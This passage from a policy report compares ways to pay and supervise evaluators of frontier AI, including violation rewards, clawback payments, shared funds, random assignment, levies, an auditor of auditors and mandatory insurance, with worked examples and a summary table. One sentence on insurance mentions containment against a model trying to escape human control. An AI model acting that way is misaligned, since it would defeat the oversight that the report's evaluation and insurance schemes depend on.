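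The argument is weaker if lawsuits rarely succeed anyway. Suppose victims would win only 15% of the time even against an uncertified developer, and that the danger covered by the certificate causes expected harm of $50 million and costs $10 million to fix. The developer would expect to pay $7.5 million in damages for that danger and $9 million for the one the certificate doesn't cover, so it would save money by fixing neither. If a certificate brought immunity from both claims, it would save the developer $16.5 million in expected damages, and the developer would spend the $10 million to earn it. Immunity would then have led the developer to fix a danger that the threat of lawsuits would not have, though victims of the other danger would get no compensation.

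## Ways to pay and supervise evaluators

Under licensing, the developer still chooses and pays its verifier. A government could instead change who pays evaluators, what they must do to be paid, or who checks their work. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, regulators, or businesses that use AI models, or through an industry levy. They don't recommend any yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

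These designs can be compared by who pays the evaluator, what earns it more money, who would discover its mistakes, and how the arrangement could fail.

### Rewards for catching violations

Bova and colleagues found through modelling that paying an evaluator for each unsafe practice it finds would fail, although this is the simplest way to encourage it to look hard.

Their model adds private regulators, licensed by a government, to Han and colleagues' race between careful and reckless companies. Each regulator first decides whether to be good or poor. A good one invests in expert staff and better tests, and in the main example it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor one saves the money and catches nobody. Suppose being good costs a regulator $1 million in profit. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how safe to be. A regulator that catches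 an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one, so cutting corners is much less attractive under a good regulator.

The model matters most where companies behave safely under a good regulator and unsafely under a poor one. Suppose the government pays a regulator $3 million for each violation it catches. A good regulator invests $1 million, and the companies notice and behave safely. It then has no violations to catch, so it loses the $1 million. A poor regulator invests nothing and catches nothing, so it breaks even. Raising the reward to $30 million makes no difference, because the good regulator still never collects it.

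The reward can even favour ineffective regulators. If an ineffective regulator catches half of all violations, it expects to earn $1.5 million from a company that is unsafe only because its regulator is ineffective.

Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. The regulators learned not to invest, and companies stayed reckless in the dilemma zone, where they would all have been better off being careful.

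This result depends on companies knowing how good their regulator is. If they didn't know, some would risk being caught, and a good regulator would earn rewards by catching them. But an AI developer could probably judge how good an evaluator is from its staff, tests and questions.

Paying regulators for the violations they find also gives them a reason to exaggerate or invent violations. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation for catching violations has the same effect if it brings in more work. Some evaluators of frontier AI may already face this incentive, since reporters and donors reward them for alarming findings.

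### Payment unless a violation slips through

Bova and colleagues propose that the government pay every regulator by default and take the money back if it finds that the regulator missed a violation. A good regulator then gets paid for deterring violations, even if it never catches one.

Let g be the payment and q the share of unsafe companies that a poor regulator catches. A good regulator's companies behave safely, so it has nothing to miss and ends up with g minus the profit it gave up by investing. A poor regulator's companies are unsafe. They race in pairs, and the formula implies that the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both, which has a probability of q². It therefore expects g × q². Being good is more profitable if

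g − profit gap > g × q²,

which means that

g > profit gap / (1 − q²).

| Share of unsafe companies a poor regulator catches (q) | Chance that it keeps its payment | Payment needed if the profit gap is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Over $1 million |
| 0.5 | 25% | Over $1.33 million |
| 0.8 | 64% | Over $2.78 million |
| 0.9 | 81% | Over $5.26 million |

The formula assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a share d of them, the payment must exceed the profit gap divided by d(1 − q²). With poor regulators that catch nobody, the government would have to pay over $5 million if it discovered one miss in five, and over $100 million if it discovered one in 100.

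Fining regulators for missing unsafe companies would reduce the payment needed. If one miss in five were discovered, a $2 million payment would be enough when combined with a fine of more than $3 million. But heavy fines might keep good regulators out of the market, since even they miss 40% of unsafe companies.

The government therefore needs to be able to find violations without the regulator's help. That is much easier for safeguards that the public will test than for safeguards against dangers such as help with biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act's threat to withdraw a verifier's licence after a bad approval has the same weakness.

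In the simulation, a payment of $1.2 million led many, but not all, regulators in the dilemma zone to be good. Companies sometimes became safe whatever their regulator did. Regulators could then stop investing without losing their payment, and companies became reckless again. Bova and colleagues report in the 2024 version of their paper that the benefits were weaker with about ten AI companies than with 50, which is a concern because frontier AI has even fewer. They also found that the scheme worked less well when rewards for violations were added.

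Good regulators can also do harm in the model, by slowing companies down when the risk is low and speed is valuable. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation, and the size of the payment affects how much of it occurs. Suppose companies will be unsafe whatever the regulator does. A good regulator catches both companies in a race 36% of the time, so it expects to keep only $432,000 of a $1.2 million payment. That doesn't cover the $1 million cost of being good, so the regulator doesn't invest and the companies continue as before. If the payment were above about $2.8 million, the regulator would invest even in this case, and would slow down companies that society might prefer to leave alone.

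In the model, a government regulator that always tested thoroughly would eliminate recklessness from the dilemma zone but cause far more overregulation. This comparison counts only the companies' gains and losses. When Bova and colleagues included harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of getting AI early, overregulation was no longer an important concern. Frontier AI evaluation mostly deals with dangers to outsiders, so the risk of overregulation is a weak reason to keep payments low.

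Bribery is a more serious problem, and the model leaves it out. A developer may gain billions by being first to market, so it could offer a regulator far more than the government does.

### Shared funds and random assignment

The Gujarat trial made auditors more honest by combining random assignment, central payment and rechecks. A plan by Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie in Tech Policy Press would bring part of that system to AI. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different developer after a set period.

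An evaluator would no longer lose its fee by upsetting a developer, but it would have to please the fund instead. Developers would provide most of the fund's money and could threaten to stop contributing if it kept choosing strict evaluators. The plan includes a protected channel for evaluators to report interference and penalties for companies that retaliate. It doesn't include regular rechecks of the evaluators' work, which were an important part of the Gujarat system.

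The fund's staff would choose the evaluators, so a developer could still lobby for one it liked. Random assignment would prevent this, provided the developer had to accept the result. If one of five evaluators is lenient, the developer has a 20% chance of getting it in a random draw. If the developer can reject up to two evaluators, drawing again from the rest each time, its chance rises to 60%. A developer may have a good reason to object, such as an evaluator's ties to a rival, but somebody else would need to decide whether it was good enough.

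Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. If only two organisations can run a demanding biology test, a developer knows roughly what to expect from either. It can also hinder whichever is chosen by providing the model late or withholding documents. With a shared fund, evaluators no longer depend on developers for fees, but they still depend on them for access unless the law guarantees it.

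A compulsory levy would stop developers from threatening to withdraw their money. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate, five companies that each spent $100 billion a year would contribute $250 million, 25 times CAISI's annual budget.

A levy of this kind already funds most of the work of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies. The levy will raise $306 million in 2026, mostly from those companies, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026).

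The companies can't refuse to pay the levy, but the government can reduce it. For 2026 the SEC cut the levy by 18.4% and the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the levy "functions as a tax on public companies". An AI levy would probably meet stronger resistance, because a few very large companies would pay nearly all of it.

### An auditor of auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to inspect audits and discipline auditors. In one of those scandals, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored signs of fraud to keep that business. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the auditors now have to satisfy an inspector as well as the client.

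Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another's work. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) uses a theoretical model to compare this peer review with inspection. In the model, expert reviewers have a good idea of which audits are suspicious and can concentrate on those. But they decide how closely to look only after the audit is finished. If they expect auditors to have been careful, they check less, and auditors who foresee this take less care. An inspector who has committed in advance to a certain amount of checking can't cut back in this way, so auditors work harder.

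In the model, expert review is better than a commitment to check a fixed share of audits only if the experts' suspicions are accurate enough. The case for a commitment gets stronger as checks become more expensive, because experts become reluctant to follow up their suspicions. Repeating an AI evaluation is very expensive, which favours a commitment, but few people outside the field can recognise a badly designed test, which favours expert review. An AI inspector might therefore do best to promise to repeat a fixed share of evaluations and ask specialists to pick out others that look suspicious.

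Audit quality has improved recently. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the PCAOB saw further improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms. The six largest firms also did better in its latest inspections, according to *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026). CPAB, Canada's equivalent of the PCAOB, found significant problems in 34% of the audits it inspected in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025 (CPAB, 2026).

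These figures don't prove that inspection caused the improvement. A problem rate of 23% is still high for a long-established profession with clear standards, though the rate across all audits could be lower if inspectors concentrate on the riskier ones.

Fewer reported problems could also mean that inspectors have become more lenient, and American enforcement has weakened. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 actions against auditors by the SEC and the PCAOB in 2025, down from 58 the year before. The PCAOB's chair resigned on 22 July, and 84% of the board's actions that year came before then. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, the new chair supported reassessing the inspection programme and asked for comments on which parts of a delayed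 quality-control standard were unnecessary. The large improvement in Canada came before these changes and under a different regulator, so American leniency can't explain it.

Auditors inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, can have less to fear after a change of government, even if the law stays the same. Brundage and colleagues want an AI version of the PCAOB to be harder for any one government to control. They propose a non-profit with several sources of funding and a board that several governments help to appoint, with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. A government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and it could pay more than a government agency to compete with developers for staff.

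An AI inspector would have no agreed right answers to check results against, so Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusion. This would catch carelessness, but not a mistake that both auditors make. Two auditors who each have an independent 30% chance of missing a danger will both miss it 9% of the time, but that could rise to 30% if they use the same flawed test.

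Standards for AI audits also go out of date quickly. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards can do more harm than good, and propose a permanent board to keep revising them. One of their examples is AutoGPT, a program released in early 2023 that used several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. Earlier tests had not looked for this danger because people had assumed a model that only produced text couldn't carry out such plans. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to examine how a company develops its models, including its data and safety culture, as well as the finished product.

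A board that can change the rules quickly can also weaken them quickly. If developers supply most of its experts, they can argue for an easier test at each revision. Publishing every change with the reasons for it would at least let outsiders see whether the standard was getting stricter or weaker.

### Insurers with money at stake

Weil would replace licensed verifiers with insurers. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would pay for harm they caused, up to the policy's limit. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose customers if it overestimated it. It could hire an independent evaluator to test the developer's models, and that evaluator would work for a client that wanted an accurate result.

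Weil expects insurers to keep watching developers after selling them a policy, and to demand safety improvements as a condition of cover. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, so it would need much less expertise in AI.

Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks UL's history supports the case for insurance instead. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment was a fire risk. It built its reputation while answering to these insurers, who paid for its mistakes.

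Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which looks like the conflict of interest that Weil objects to in AI. He argues that this still works because toaster buyers are usually the ones a toaster would hurt, so they look for a mark they trust. But much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought the product. His explanation is plausible, but UL's record also shows that a tester can keep its good reputation long after insurers stop paying for its work.

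Car insurance is a closer parallel. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry insurance for harm they cause to others, and insurers fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which car a driver buys, but the driver's insurer has to pay when that car hits a pedestrian.

A developer could still shop around for an optimistic insurer. Suppose a policy's true expected cost is $10 million a year, and insurers' estimates typically miss by $2 million in either direction. The lowest of five estimates will be about $7.7 million on average. This is the same effect as publishing the best of five test results, except that an insurer that estimates too low eventually loses money. Experienced insurers add a margin to their prices to allow for this.

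### Catastrophes beyond an insurer's means

Weil admits that insurance works badly for the most extreme risks. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any insurer could pay. Suppose an insurer can pay at most $10 billion. An accident with a 1% annual chance of causing $1 billion of harm costs it an expected $10 million a year. A catastrophe with a 0.1% annual chance of causing $16 trillion of harm costs it the same, because its loss is capped at $10 billion. The two risks would add the same amount to the developer's premium, although the catastrophe's expected harm is 1,600 times as large.

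He offers several partial remedies. Insurers could be required to disclose their risk assessments and be held liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each developer would then have a reason to press its rivals for higher standards, because their carelessness could cost it money. The government could also cover part of the largest losses, though developers might take less care if they expected taxpayers to pay.

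Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that could have happened. Developers would then pay for risks before a catastrophe occurred. But courts can only punish near misses they know about, and the threat of enormous damages would give companies another reason not to search their own records.

Weil's most practical argument is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large losses. Better containment might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and it would also help against a model trying to escape human control. This is much less true of other precautions. The largest AI claims so far include copyright and defamation, and an insurer worried about those has little reason to test whether a model can help make a virus. Weil accepts that such dangers still require public oversight.

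### What insurers offered and excluded in 2026

Insurers have little data on past AI losses to use in setting prices. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites, computer systems and nuclear reactors before those had a history of losses. They only need a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and they can charge more when a model is hard to evaluate. Developers would then save money by being more open.

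Many insurers have so far preferred to avoid the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general business liability policies in January, and one insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Not every insurer with permission to use an exclusion intends to do so. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to.

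Some specialists sell AI insurance. Munich Re pays out if a model performs worse than an agreed target. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer for problems such as false answers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company covers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. These policies mostly serve businesses that use AI, and their limits are far smaller than the losses a frontier developer could cause. OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

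Insurers worry most that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies worth $25 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $250 million in a typical year and almost never more than $500 million. If every customer uses the same model and the claims come all at once or not at all, it will usually pay nothing but has a 1% chance of owing $25 billion. The average cost is the same in both cases, but a $25 billion loss could easily bankrupt the insurer.

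Insurers also can't see how their customers use AI or whether the promised safeguards exist. Developers' restrictions on their most powerful models make this worse. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

If the law required developers to buy more insurance than insurers were willing to sell, it would amount to a ban on developing frontier models. If the government lowered the minimum to the few hundred million dollars available today, a large developer could treat the premium as a minor expense. A developer might also set up its own insurance subsidiary, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored. The subsidiary would be spending the developer's own money and would have no reason to judge risks more strictly than the developer does, so a law like the one Weil proposes would have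 to require an outside insurer.

Cyber insurance is the strongest evidence against relying on insurers to improve safety. In a 2025 study cited by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making customers improve their security. The insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and may have helped finance more attacks by reimbursing ransoms. They had their own money at stake, as Weil recommends, but they couldn't see much of their customers' security and didn't systematically share incident data.

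CSIS therefore proposes a national database of AI incidents and licensed verifiers that would tell insurers whether a customer's safeguards exist. Insurers would still need evaluators' work and would become another client for it. An evaluator that wanted to report bad news would be better off working for an insurer than for the developer, at least when the news concerned harms the insurer would have to pay for.

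### Combining the designs

Some of these designs can offset one another's weaknesses. A compulsory levy could pay for randomly assigned evaluators, and an oversight board could repeat some of their tests to find what they missed, which Bova and colleagues' payment scheme depends on. All the designs still need a law guaranteeing access to the models.

| Design | Who pays | What earns the evaluator money | Who discovers its mistakes | Distortion it removes | Distortion it leaves |
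|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each violation caught | Government | Finding violations | Nobody in particular | Fear of losing the developer's fee | Deterring violations earns nothing, and exaggerating them may pay |
| Payment unless a violation slips through | Government | Having no known misses | Government monitors | The extra profit from superficial testing | Misses that nobody discovers; overregulation if the payment is too high |
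| Shared voluntary fund | Developers together | Satisfying the fund | A second reviewer, if the fund hires one | Dependence on one developer's fee | Developers can lobby the fund or stop contributing |
| Random assignment | A shared fund or levy | Being in the pool, with bonuses for accuracy if someone rechecks | Whoever repeats the tests | Evaluator shopping | Few specialists to draw from; developers still control access |
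| Compulsory levy | All large developers | Depends on who spends the levy | Depends on who spends the levy | Developers' threats to withdraw funding | Governments can cut the budget |
| Auditor of auditors | A levy pays the inspectors; developers may still pay evaluators | Keeping clients and accreditation | Inspectors | Carelessness and dishonesty that inspectors can recognise | Pressure to please clients; mistakes that everyone makes; political interference |
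| Mandatory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Accurate estimates for the insurer | Insurers, when victims make claims | Leniency about harms the insurer must pay for | Catastrophes larger than the insurer's capital; refusal to offer cover |
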